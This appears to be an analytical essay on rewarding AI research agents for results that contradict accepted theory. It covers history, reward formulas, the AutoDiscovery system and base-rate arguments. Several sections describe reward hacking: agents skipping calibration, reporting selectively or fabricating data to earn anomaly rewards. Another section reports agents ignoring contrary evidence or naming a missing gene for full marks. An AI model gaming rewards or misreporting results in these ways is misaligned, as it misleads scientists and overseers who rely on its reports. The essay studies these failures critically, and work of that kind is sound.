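# Rewarding AI systems for scientific anomalies, and the problem of manufactured anomalies

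## What is an anomaly, and why would anyone reward an AI system for finding one?

An anomaly is an observation that differs from an accepted theory's prediction by more than the stated uncertainty, whatever the cause. A planet that strays from its calculated path is an anomaly, and so is a wrong reading from a thermometer that nobody yet knows is broken. Some anomalies have led to the discovery of new laws of physics or new planets, but far more have probably led to the discovery of a fault in the equipment.

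An anomaly reward increases with how strongly a reported observation contradicts accepted theory. It is meant to train or steer AI systems that do scientific research to report surprising results instead of leaving them out. However, a discovery and a mistake can look the same when a result first comes in, and the mistake is usually easier to produce.

### An agent with a microscope

An agent is a program that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In current research agents, a large language model chooses the actions, and ordinary software called the scaffold passes its requests to tools and returns the results. The agent's policy is the rule it learned in training for choosing actions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state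 s. The state consists of the task description and everything that has happened so far in the run.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The designers' goals affect training only through the reward. Reward hacking is earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

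Something close to reward hacking has already turned up in automated research. *The AI Scientist*, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, could edit its experiment code inside a sandbox with fixed time limits, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces the changes it made to its own execution scripts. Nobody was training the system on a reward at that point, so this is not a clear case. Optimising for a scientific target can also produce bad results without any tampering. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that optimised for the predicted stability of crystals. Materials scientists judged many of the results impossible to make or useless.

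In one of the test laboratories that Ríos-García and colleagues built, an agent operates a real atomic force microscope, an instrument that maps a surface with a very fine tip and can measure friction along the way. At the easiest level, the instructions fix every scan setting. At the hardest, the agent gets only an objective, chooses where to scan, and must derive a mathematical relationship from its measurements. A scoring function grades the outcome. The researchers used these scores to compare models rather than train them, but they note that the same environments could supply training signals.

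Suppose an AI agent studies friction and reports the relationship it finds. An ordinary scoring rule gives the report the highest reward when that relationship matches the known one, while an anomaly reward is highest when it is far from the known one. One possible measure of this distance is Bayesian surprise, which is how much the data change an observer's beliefs.

### Four causes of one discrepancy

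Say the friction comes out well above the textbook value, outside the error bars. Four quite different things could be behind it.

An anomaly may be due to chance. Every measurement has some random scatter, and if the scatter follows the usual bell curve, a result lands more than three standard deviations from the correct value about once in 370 tries. An agent that checks a thousand quantities for which the theory is exactly right would find, on average, two or three apparent anomalies of that size. Such fluctuations fade as more data come in.

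An artifact is an apparent anomaly caused by the instrument, the material, the data handling or the analysis. The 2011 measurement in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light was an artifact. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mentions measurements of how well solid battery materials conduct ions, some of which reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material. People in the field know this but seldom write it down. Such errors are often systematic, meaning that they shift every measurement the same way, so collecting more data only narrows the error bars around the wrong value.

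The two remaining causes both make the discrepancy a true anomaly, which is one caused by a feature of nature that the accepted theory, as applied, leaves out or gets wrong. Applying a law to a particular case requires further assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. To calculate where Uranus will be next year, for example, an astronomer needs both Newton's law of gravitation and a list of the bodies pulling on Uranus. A true anomaly can mean that the law is wrong, or that the law is right and an auxiliary assumption is wrong.

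Nineteenth-century astronomy produced one of each, and Urbain Le Verrier worked on both. Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was disturbing it, calculated that planet's position, and in 1846 wrote to the observatory in Berlin. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on the night the letter arrived. The list of planets had been wrong, and Newton's law needed no change. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves forward faster than Newtonian theory allows. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen body, or a belt of them, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan.

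Vulcan did not exist, and Newton's law of gravity was wrong. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift by an extra tenth of an arcsecond each time around the Sun. Over a century, that adds up to the missing 43 arcseconds without another planet.

In 1859, nothing in the data showed that Mercury was the revolutionary case and Uranus the routine one. The essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* uses the two planets to make this point (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check). A committed Newtonian who failed to find Vulcan could reasonably build a bigger telescope, then suspect a cloud of dust, then suspect the instruments. Any of these might have worked, and the search for an unseen planet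 had already worked for Uranus.

The search for Vulcan also produced false observations. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, told Le Verrier that he had watched a small black dot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and announced the planet in January 1860, and Lescarbault received the Légion d'honneur. An astronomer in Brazil had been observing the Sun at the same moment through a stronger telescope and had seen nothing. Further sightings came in for almost two decades. A real Vulcan would have saved Newton's theory of gravity, so rewards led to errors that supported the accepted theory long before anyone thought of rewarding contradictions in particular.

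### The case for an anomaly reward

The argument for rewarding anomalies starts from how agents behave when they are scored in the usual way. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 benchmark questions about gene activity in single cells and altered copies of the data files, either removing the evidence for the official answer or making it point to a different one. They ran agents built on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on every version. The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data at all. When the data pointed to a different answer, only 61% of their runs gave that answer. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the file, named that gene anyway, and got full marks.

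The scoring matters more here than the agents, because the benchmark kept its original answer key even for the reversed data. As a result, a run that followed the reversed data scored below a run that ignored them nearly nine times in ten. Using that score as a training reward would reward agents for overlooking contrary evidence.

In most of the runs that stuck to the old answer, the agent never mentioned that the data contradicted well-established biology. A biologist might also distrust such a file, but healthy distrust would include noting the conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents could read the data. What they already knew seems to have made them less likely to follow it, though hiding the names removes other cues as well, and Zhang and Li do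 not claim to have found the only cause.

Ríos-García and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 25,000 runs across eight fields. In the traces they analysed, agents gathered evidence and then ignored it 68% of the time, and they revised a belief after a refutation 26% of the time. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact rates have probably changed.

Bisht and colleagues trace the problem to training. Journals prefer positive results that fit prevailing theory, language models learn from journals, and later training on human preferences pulls the models further towards consensus. A system rewarded only for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard a material that performs far worse than simulated, even when the mismatch was the best available clue to a fault in the simulation. Their historical example is Dan Shechtman, who recorded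 a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry in 1982, when crystallographers held such symmetry to be impossible. Colleagues were hostile for years, but he won the Nobel prize in chemistry in 2011. Bisht and colleagues' claim that a statistical model would likely have discarded the pattern is plausible, but it rests on a thought experiment.

Much of this writing draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who divided research into "normal science", which works inside an accepted framework, and rarer "paradigm shifts", which replace the framework. *The Denario project* (2025) uses the same division to ask how AI agents will affect research. Kuhn held that discovery begins when someone becomes aware of an anomaly. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) builds on that claim, with penicillin as its example, to argue that scientific anomalies should be a grand challenge for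 machine learning. It cautions that a scientific anomaly is a departure from the paradigm, which is not the same as a rare data point. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposes a more modest role for machines, in which they pick out surprises and human scientists make sense of them.

Recent writers are more worried. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta warns of "hypernormal science", in which prediction inside current frameworks keeps improving while the ability to ask new kinds of question shrinks. An automated research system has to rate its own ideas, and the available measures (simulated peer review, agreement with established results) all favour ideas that fit existing frameworks. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the same concern, that paradigm shifts will become rarer. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026)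 calls for AI systems that map the failures and anomalies of the current paradigm, and for scientific "red teams" that question its foundations. A debunker, an agent rewarded for finding the ordinary cause of a claimed anomaly, has nearly the opposite job.

Some of this supports an anomaly reward less directly than it first appears to. Djajadikerta's best example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they fell with height above the Thames, as the theory of bad air predicted. The real cause was dirty water, but Farr's records agreed with the accepted theory, so an agent rewarded for finding contradictions would have found nothing in them to report. *The Industrialization of Research* questions whether current systems can judge which anomalies deserve to be taken seriously, and an anomaly reward depends on that judgement.

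There are milder alternatives to rewarding anomalies. *EurekaBench* (2026) suggests rewarding agents for testing the mechanisms they propose and backing them with experiments, and Thais and colleagues want systems that flag contradictions instead of ignoring them. Both approaches would reward good conduct whatever the result. An anomaly reward is attractive because it pushes harder against a bias that looks strong.

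### Chlorine, and the merits of looking away

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout noticed that the atomic weights of the elements seemed to be whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen, and suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen. Chlorine did not fit, because its weight came out near 35.5. Prout's followers first blamed impurities, but no chemical treatment removed them. They then tried half a hydrogen atom as the basic unit, and later a quarter, but better measurements moved chlorine to about 35.46, which did not match any simple fraction. In 1860, after about twenty years of careful weighing, Jean Stas declared that experiment contradicted the hypothesis.

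Stas's measurements were sound, but his conclusion was mostly wrong. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in mass. There are roughly three atoms of mass 35 for every one of mass 37, so the average is close to 35.5. Each isotope's mass is within one per cent of a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Prout's idea was close to the truth, but it was tested using an auxiliary assumption that was false and that nobody could have checked at the time, that a chemically pure element contains only one kind of atom.

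The chemists who refused to give up on Prout therefore did well. The essay on RLVR concludes from their example that science needs people who hold on to a research programme unreasonably long, because the verdict on a theory can take decades or centuries, far too long for a training loop. Heliocentrism faced the same delay. If the Earth moves, nearer stars should shift slightly against farther ones over the year, but nobody measured such a shift until 1838.

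This is a good but partial objection to anomaly rewards. Prout's defenders kept weighing chlorine, more and more precisely, but didn't abandon the theory because of the result. Prout's case is a reason not to treat every solid anomaly as a refutation, but a much weaker reason not to pay somebody to measure chlorine well.

A simpler reason to ignore a claimed anomaly is the base rate, the share of such claims that are true. Where that share is low, a scientist who dismisses the next sensational result will usually be right and will save a good deal of time. Rewarding AI agents for anomalies encourages them to take such results seriously, but it also gives them a reason to produce more false claims.

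### Manufactured anomalies

A manufactured anomaly is an artifact that exists or gets reported because a reward favoured it, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. In the mildest form, every report is an honest account of what the instrument showed. Suppose one version of the microscope agent recalibrates before each session and another often skips this step. The second version's instrument drifts, so its friction values move further from the textbook values and it earns more under an anomaly reward. Training then makes skipped calibrations more common.

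An agent can go further by reporting selectively. It scans forty patches of the surface, or analyses one patch in forty ways, and writes up only the result that deviates most. Each number is real, but by leaving out the other thirty-nine, the agent turns an ordinary fluctuation into an artifact of the analysis. Human researchers do this too, but Bisht and colleagues expect automated loops of forming and testing hypotheses to amplify it by orders of magnitude. They propose that AI systems register every hypothesis in a public repository before testing it.

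Fabrication, which means reporting a value with no measurement behind it, is the most extreme case. Thais and colleagues point out that a scientist who invents data risks their career, whereas an AI system risks nothing. They also cite a count of more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Invented references are easier to check than invented data, yet reviewers missed them.

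The natural response is a replication gate, a rule that gives the anomaly reward only after independent replication succeeds. In an independent replication, people or agents with no stake in the claim test it again, sharing as little of the original experiment's equipment, material, code and assumptions as possible. An invented friction value or a lucky scan will seldom reappear in another laboratory. But a shared error, meaning a systematic error present in both the original experiment and its replications, may well reappear. Two laboratories that buy the same faulty tips and run the same analysis code can agree to three decimals and both be wrong. It is therefore an open question whether a replication gate is enough, or whether it would train agents to find errors that replicate.

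## How can a reward for contradicting accepted theory be calculated?

An anomaly reward must assign each report a number. Designers can give a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, or they can base the reward on how improbable the data are, how far the data change an observer's beliefs, or how much the data improve the observer's predictions. An agent can receive any of these rewards before anyone has validated the result.

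To compare the formulas, suppose the friction microscope from the earlier example has drifted and reads too high. The textbook friction law is correct, so any reward the agent receives is for an artifact.

### Counting standard deviations

The simplest rule expresses the discrepancy in units of the stated uncertainty σ and compares it with a threshold z₀:

z = (measured value − predicted value) / σ

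reward = B if |z| ≥ z₀, otherwise 0

Particle physicists conventionally require five standard deviations (five sigma) before claiming a discovery. Under that threshold, a drift of three sigma earns the agent nothing and a drift of six sigma earns the whole bonus B. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because an agent at 4.9 sigma gets no sign that it is close, and one at 50 sigma gets no more than one at five. The agent can also reach the threshold without changing the measured value, since halving the stated uncertainty doubles z.

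Surprisal does away with the threshold and pays more the less probable the data are:

surprisal = −ln p(data | accepted theory)

The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a measurement on a continuous scale, a practical version uses the probability of a deviation at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. On a bell curve, that probability is about 1 in 370 at three sigma, which gives 5.9 nats, and about 2 in a billion at six sigma, which gives 20 nats.

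The reward doesn't depend on what caused the deviation, because the accepted theory is the only hypothesis in the formula and surprisal measures how badly the data fit it. The reward for a six-sigma deviation is 20 nats whether it comes from a drifting microscope, a new law of friction or a typing error.

A reward based on surprisal would also reward random noise, which is easy to produce. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi's "snow-screen paradox", in which any particular pattern of static on a television screen is extremely improbable, yet a viewer learns nothing from watching one pattern after another.

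### Measuring a change of belief

Itti and Baldi's answer was Bayesian surprise. As *Novelty or Surprise?* sets out, they defined it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) ln [P(M | D) / P(M)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses M that the observer considers. P(M) is the prior, the observer's belief in M before seeing the data D, and P(M | D) is the posterior, the belief after updating on D with Bayes' theorem. If the data change no beliefs, every logarithm is zero, so the surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi also named a unit of surprise, the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of belief in a single hypothesis.

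A short calculation connects Bayesian surprise to surprisal. By Bayes' theorem, P(M | D) / P(M) equals p(D | M) / p(D). Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives an identity that appears in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*:

−ln p(D) = Bayesian surprise + average of −ln p(D | M)

Here p(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the observer's hypotheses, whereas the surprisal reward uses the probability under the accepted theory alone. The last term measures how unpredictable the data remain after the observer has learned from them. For television static, this term is very large because no hypothesis predicts individual pixels, while the Bayesian surprise is close to zero.

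Back at the microscope, suppose the observer starts with a belief of 0.01 that the friction law fails here. Let the reading be 900 times as probable if the law fails as if it holds, which a deviation of around four sigma can achieve. With no other hypothesis in play, the belief in a violation rises to 0.9, and the Bayesian surprise is

0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats

A third hypothesis is that the instrument is faulty. If a faulty instrument would be as likely to produce this reading as a real violation, the combined posterior probability of these two explanations is divided between them in proportion to their priors.

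| Prior belief in an instrument fault | Belief in a violation after the reading | Surprise about the violation alone | Surprise over all hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.8 nats | 3.8 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.32 nats | 2.7 nats |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.004 nats | 0.68 nats |

The reading is the same in every row. An observer that already had good reason to distrust the microscope barely changes its belief about the friction law, and the reward for the artifact is about a thousandth of what it is with an observer that never considered a fault.

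The right-hand column shows that listing instrument error among the hypotheses is not enough. Finding out that a microscope is faulty is itself a large change of belief, so a reward that covers every belief still gives 2.7 nats when the observer had assigned a fault a 5% chance. Most of that reward is for learning about the instrument. A designer who wants to reward learning about nature should include instrument error in the observer's model and then score only the change in belief about the violation.

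Bayesian surprise about a single claim also has a ceiling, unlike surprisal. The ceiling is −ln of the prior, which is 4.6 nats for a prior of 0.01 and 13.8 nats for a prior of one in a million. The largest rewards therefore go to overturning the observer's firmest beliefs, by establishing the claims it thought least likely. If its beliefs follow the base rates, those claims are also the least likely to be true. The formula rewards changes of mind in either direction, so an agent could earn a reward by confirming something the observer doubted. This makes Bayesian surprise a slightly odd fit for a reward aimed at contradictions.

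### Paying for better predictions

Research on artificial curiosity, which tries to get agents to explore by rewarding them for learning, encountered the noise problem early. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first such agents were rewarded for prediction error. A source of endless randomness, the "noisy TV", could trap them because their prediction error stayed high. Later designs instead rewarded reductions in prediction error.

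Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on such agents since 1990, puts this in terms of data compression. In the scheme that Schmidhuber (2008) describes in *Driven by Compression Progress*, an agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a model that encodes the whole record in fewer bits. Its reward is the saving:

reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

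Schmidhuber calls this quantity interestingness and describes it as the steepness of the learning curve. An agent soon stops earning reward in a dark room, because it can already predict everything it sees, and it earns none from white noise, because no model can compress the record. In physics, by contrast, Newton's law of gravity compresses many observations of falling objects, and general relativity allows further compression by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions.

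The agent is therefore rewarded for an anomaly only once it has made the anomaly predictable. But it can do that without explaining the anomaly. As early as 1859, an astronomer could have shortened the record of Mercury's positions by adding a fixed correction to its orbit, without knowing why the correction was needed.

A steady drift works the same way. Suppose a thousand friction readings all come out four sigma too high. A code built for the textbook law uses about z²/2 extra nats on each reading, which for z = 4 is 8 nats, or 11.5 bits. Once the model learns to add a constant, the agent earns around 11,500 bits, minus the few needed to encode the constant. Compression progress screens out noise and isolated glitches, but not systematic errors, which can be as regular as a law of nature. Distinguishing this drift from a real change in the friction law requires readings from other microscopes,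 which the same correction would compress only if the law had changed.

Learning progress is also harder to measure than prediction error. Amayuelas and colleagues mention WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses about its environment. Prediction error worked best as its reward, and a reward based on learning progress did worse because of problems in estimating that progress.

### AutoDiscovery, step by step

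AutoDiscovery, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses Bayesian surprise as its reward. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give the system a dataset, a description of the data and a Python environment, but no research question or laboratory. Language-model agents propose an experiment on the data, state a hypothesis about its outcome, write and run the code, and review the result. Each run of the system covers 500 hypotheses.

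The system finds out what the model believes by asking it repeatedly. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothesis that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts the property damage. Before the experiment, the system asks GPT-4o 30 separate times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yeses. Afterward, it adds the experiment's results to the prompt and asks another 30 times.

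Suppose the counts are 3 and 28. The system represents belief with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. The prior has a mean of (1 + 3) / (2 + 30), or 0.125. The posterior pools both rounds, so its mean is (1 + 3 + 28) / (2 + 60), or 0.52. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves is about 11 nats. In the original version, however, the reward did not depend on the size of the divergence. It was 1 whenever the mean belief crossed 0.5, as it does here. The paper calls such a crossing a "surprisal", but the word has a different meaning in the formula above. In effect, this reward was a fixed bonus for crossing a threshold, measured in belief instead of sigma.

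Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, decides what to investigate next. Every node in the tree is a hypothesis that the system has tested. To choose where to grow the tree, the system scores each branch as

average reward in the branch + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(branch))

where N counts visits and C sets how strongly the search favours branches it has neglected. The model proposes a new experiment with the earlier results along that branch in its prompt, the agents carry it out, and the new reward updates the averages all the way back to the root. Branches that have produced surprises get more experiments.

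This reward steers a search but does not train the model, GPT-4o, whose weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues observe that the results persist in the tree and not in an updated model. If a faulty analysis produces a surprise, the search will run more experiments on that branch, with the faulty result in each prompt. But the agent will be no more prone to faults when the next run starts. Using the same score as a training reward would remove that protection.

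### What the tests of AutoDiscovery measured

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. With the same reward and budget, tree search found 5–29% more hypotheses that surprised the model than competing search strategies, and it performed best on 17 datasets. This is evidence only about how well the strategies search, because they were evaluated on the same surprise they were rewarded for finding.

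In another comparison, the team replaced Bayesian surprise with rewards based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, using the share of yes answers to guide the search. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject then rated 1,620 hypotheses from four of the datasets, with three raters for each. Bayesian surprise scored 0.67 for how often its findings surprised the raters, compared with 0.21 for usefulness, 0.15 for interest and 0.11 for asking directly about surprise. The 0.67 is a little puzzling, because the scores for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.62, and an ordinary average cannot exceed all its parts. But the gap to the other rewards is wide enough that this hardly matters. A model's own opinion of what is surprising seems to be a poor guide to what changes its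 answers.

None of this tests whether the findings are true. The raters marked their belief in each hypothesis on a slider, typically rating 20 hypotheses in about 20 minutes. Nobody asked them to check the data or the code, so an artifact could surprise them just as it could surprise a model.

The manual checks came somewhat closer to testing whether the findings were true. Team members reviewed 175 nodes from a single run on a body mass index dataset. They judged that the available data could test the hypothesis in 98.6% of the experiments and that the code followed the plan in 98.0%. A study can pass both checks and still reach a false conclusion, for instance because the original survey was biased. The percentages also cover surprising and unsurprising nodes together, so faulty analyses could make up far more than 2% of the surprising ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the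 models occasionally introduce attributes that the dataset does not support, that prompt instructions do not fully prevent this, and that spurious findings may result without human oversight.

AutoDiscovery's observer is close to the top row of the table above. The system asks the model whether a hypothesis is true or false, and doesn't offer "the analysis is wrong" as an answer. A sceptical model could still discount a doubtful analysis, but one small test by the team makes that look unlikely. GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no earlier belief. Pooling the two rounds of answers, as AutoDiscovery does, kept the belief at 0.74. Pooling usefully limits how much a faulty result changes the belief, but it limits the effect of a sound result just as much.

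In February 2026 the team replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the formula with the change in mean belief. They also made the reward continuous, because the search had been discarding useful information from many hypotheses near the old threshold. Five grades from "definitely false" to "definitely true", plus an option to abstain, replaced yes and no. Users can also set how heavily new evidence counts. Lowering that weight reduces the reward for artifacts, but also for true anomalies.

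### Surprises that earlier findings already implied

Another flaw was that the original system compared every result with the model's initial beliefs, so a finding that followed from an earlier one could count as a new surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) show the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief, and they count a surprise when the mean belief then moves by at least 0.3. This reduced the number of surprises by 37.5%. Human experts saw the same problem on a smaller scale, judging that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

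Using the corrected reward in the old search barely changed the number of new surprises it found. The team also had to filter out hypotheses that earlier results implied, discard near-duplicates and favour unfamiliar areas. Together these changes raised the number by about 31%.

Agarwal and colleagues call the discarded surprises "spurious", by which they mean redundant, and a redundant finding can be true. The correction may make errors harder to remove. It treats earlier findings as evidence, so if an early one is an artifact, later results that share the artifact look unsurprising and a correct result looks like the anomaly. Repeating an experiment and getting the same answer earns almost no reward. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look under stronger or conflicting evidence, and say that open-ended research will need better verification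 of evidence.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress." They examined failed runs on NewtonBench, a test in which agents try to recover altered physical laws from simulated experiments. In the most common failure, the agent made a claim that its own data did not support, sometimes because it had misread or invented an outcome. The agent would earn a reward based on belief for such a claim if the observer accepted it without checking.

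Their remedy, a scaffold called EpiCompass, checks each hypothesis against the recorded data and marks every observation as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. This reduced unsupported claims, as one would expect, because an invented outcome has no entry in the record. However, EpiCompass has no way to mark an observation as wrong. That does little harm in a simulator, where readings come from the hidden law with at most some noise. But it would count every reading from the drifting microscope against the textbook law, because those readings would be real entries in the record.

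## Why does such a reward favour errors over discoveries?

An anomaly reward gives the same score to an anomaly caused by a faulty microscope as to one caused by a faulty law of friction, so its effect on an agent depends on how often each occurs. In tests of well-established laws, faulty instruments and analyses are far more common than faulty laws. The agent also can't change how many laws are faulty, but it can produce more errors by taking less care.

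### Counting true and false claims

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated what share of a field's claimed findings should be true. He had medicine in mind, but the same calculation gives the base rate of anomaly claims. It needs three numbers:

- v, the violation rate: the share of tests in which the accepted theory really does fail
- W, the power: the probability that a test detects a violation when there is one
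- a, the artifact rate: the probability that a test leads to an anomaly claim when the theory is right (for simplicity, this includes chance flukes)

Out of N tests, vN involve a real violation, and the agent detects vWN of them. The other (1 − v)N tests yield a(1 − v)N false claims. The share of claims that are true is therefore

base rate = vW / [vW + (1 − v)a]

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 tests of well-established laws, and the laws really fail in 10 of them. With a power of 0.8, it finds 8 of the 10. If the artifact rate is 1%, the other 9,990 tests produce about 100 false claims. Only 8 of the 108 claims, or about 7%, are then true. True claims would outnumber false ones only if the artifact rate were below about one in 1,250 tests.

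Nobody knows the real violation rate, and 10 in 10,000 may be too high. There is better evidence on the artifact rate. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared measurements of the same quantity. In particle physics, 2.4% of the pairs differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. For stable particles, which are easier to study, 0.7% did. If errors followed a bell curve, only about 6 pairs in 10 million would differ by that much. These figures are only a rough guide, because they compare measurements with each other, and either could be wrong, rather than with a theory. But they make an artifact rate of around 1% look reasonable.

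### What carelessness earns

Now suppose the agent receives one unit of reward for every claim, and nobody checks the claims. The table compares several ways the agent could change its work.

| Agent, over 10,000 tests | True claims | False claims | Total payment | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8 | 100 | 108 | 7% |
| Detects every real violation | 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| Picks tests where violations are ten times as common | 80 | 99 | 179 | 45% |
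| Takes less care, which triples the artifact rate | 8 | 300 | 308 | 3% |
| Produces no artifacts | 8 | 0 | 8 | 100% |

An agent can earn 200 extra rewards by being careless but only two by perfecting its detection, because there are only two more violations to find. If it eliminated its artifacts, it would lose 93% of its reward.

The third row is the best case for the reward, because an agent earns more by looking in promising places, as a designer would want. But that takes insight and adds only 71 payments. Careless work might also hide some real violations in noise, but even if it hid all eight, the loss would be tiny compared with the gain.

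Ioannidis modelled the same effect as bias, meaning the share of analyses that should have found nothing but are reported as findings. In his example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten of the variants really have one. Without bias, a statistically significant result has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true. With a bias of 10%, the chance drops to 4.4 in 10,000.

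### How training wears away calibration

Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms widely used to train language-model agents. In the simplest version, the training procedure makes the following change for each action a in a run:

change in θ = η × reward × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The last factor is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. The update therefore makes every action that came before a reward more likely, whether or not it caused the reward.

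Suppose a single parameter, the log odds of calibrating, controls whether the microscope agent calibrates before a test. The agent starts by calibrating 90% of the time, and skipping calibration triples the artifact rate. In 10,000 tests, it calibrates 9,000 times and receives about 97 rewards. It skips calibration 1,000 times and receives about 31. Each of the 97 rewards raises the log odds by 0.1η, but each of the 31 lowers them by 0.9η, because rewarding a less likely action changes the parameter more. The net change is 9.7η − 27.7η, or −18η.

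With a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of calibrating falls from 90% to 88%. If the average update repeats, the agent calibrates about half the time after seven such batches and less than a tenth of the time after fourteen. A real model has billions of parameters and noisier rewards, so these speeds are only illustrative. But as long as skipping calibration earns more, the average update makes skipping it more likely.

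The update is the same even if the agent reports every reading honestly. The reward would discourage other checks at least as much. For example, an agent that repeats a strange measurement and discovers a fault loses the reward for that run.

Something similar happens in the simulated human laboratories of Smaldino and McElreath (2016), *The natural selection of bad science*. In the simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and publish their new positive results. The laboratories never cheat, but they differ in effort. More effort reduces false positives but slows the work. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a high payoff.

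In the model, a laboratory at the starting level of effort gets a positive result for 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. At a fifth of that effort, it gets one for 20% and also tests more hypotheses, so it has about two and a half times as many results to publish. Over the generations, effort fell sharply and false discoveries multiplied.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. They found a coding error in how laboratories chose between new and repeat studies, but the main result held. In their version, the share of false hypotheses that gave a positive result rose to 67%. At that rate, nearly nine in ten positive results are false if one hypothesis in ten is true and statistical power is 0.8.

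These laboratories spread their habits by copying, though, not by gradient updates. Researchers do not seem to have trained an agent on a reward for violating accepted laws in any well-known experiment, although an obscure or unpublished one may exist. AutoDiscovery's reward only steered a search. The claim that training would gradually worsen calibration is therefore a prediction from how the algorithm works, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

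### Why paying more for larger deviations makes it worse

So far, every claim has received the same reward. A reward based on surprisal instead gives about 14 nats for a five-sigma deviation and 53 nats for a ten-sigma one. Under this reward, the agent scores higher by letting its microscope drift further, so training favours longer and longer gaps between calibrations.

This matters more because very large errors are much more common than a bell curve implies. In Bailey's particle-physics data, 0.4% of comparisons differed by more than ten sigma, about one in six of those that differed by more than five. Real violations of well-tested laws are more likely to be small, because earlier experiments would probably have detected large ones. The largest rewards will therefore tend to go to errors.

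A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about training language models on flawed rewards, shows that selecting for very high scores can do almost no better than selecting at random. Let each item's score be U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error independent of V, and select only the items that score above some threshold. Suppose X has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than on a bell curve, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. Then, as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the selected items approaches the average for all items.

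When a score is extreme enough, one enormous error is a much more likely explanation than an enormous true value. If V and X instead followed identical bell curves centred on zero, true value would on average account for half of any high score, and selecting high scores would work quite well.

For an anomaly reward, V is the size of the real violation and X is the experimental error. The disagreements that Bailey collected fit curves with tails heavy enough for the theorem. It is harder to say whether real violations have a lighter tail. This is plausible for well-tested laws, but an experiment under new conditions could reveal a large violation.

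This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Ioannidis similarly suggested that, in research by people, very large and highly significant effects may more often be signs of bias than of important discoveries.

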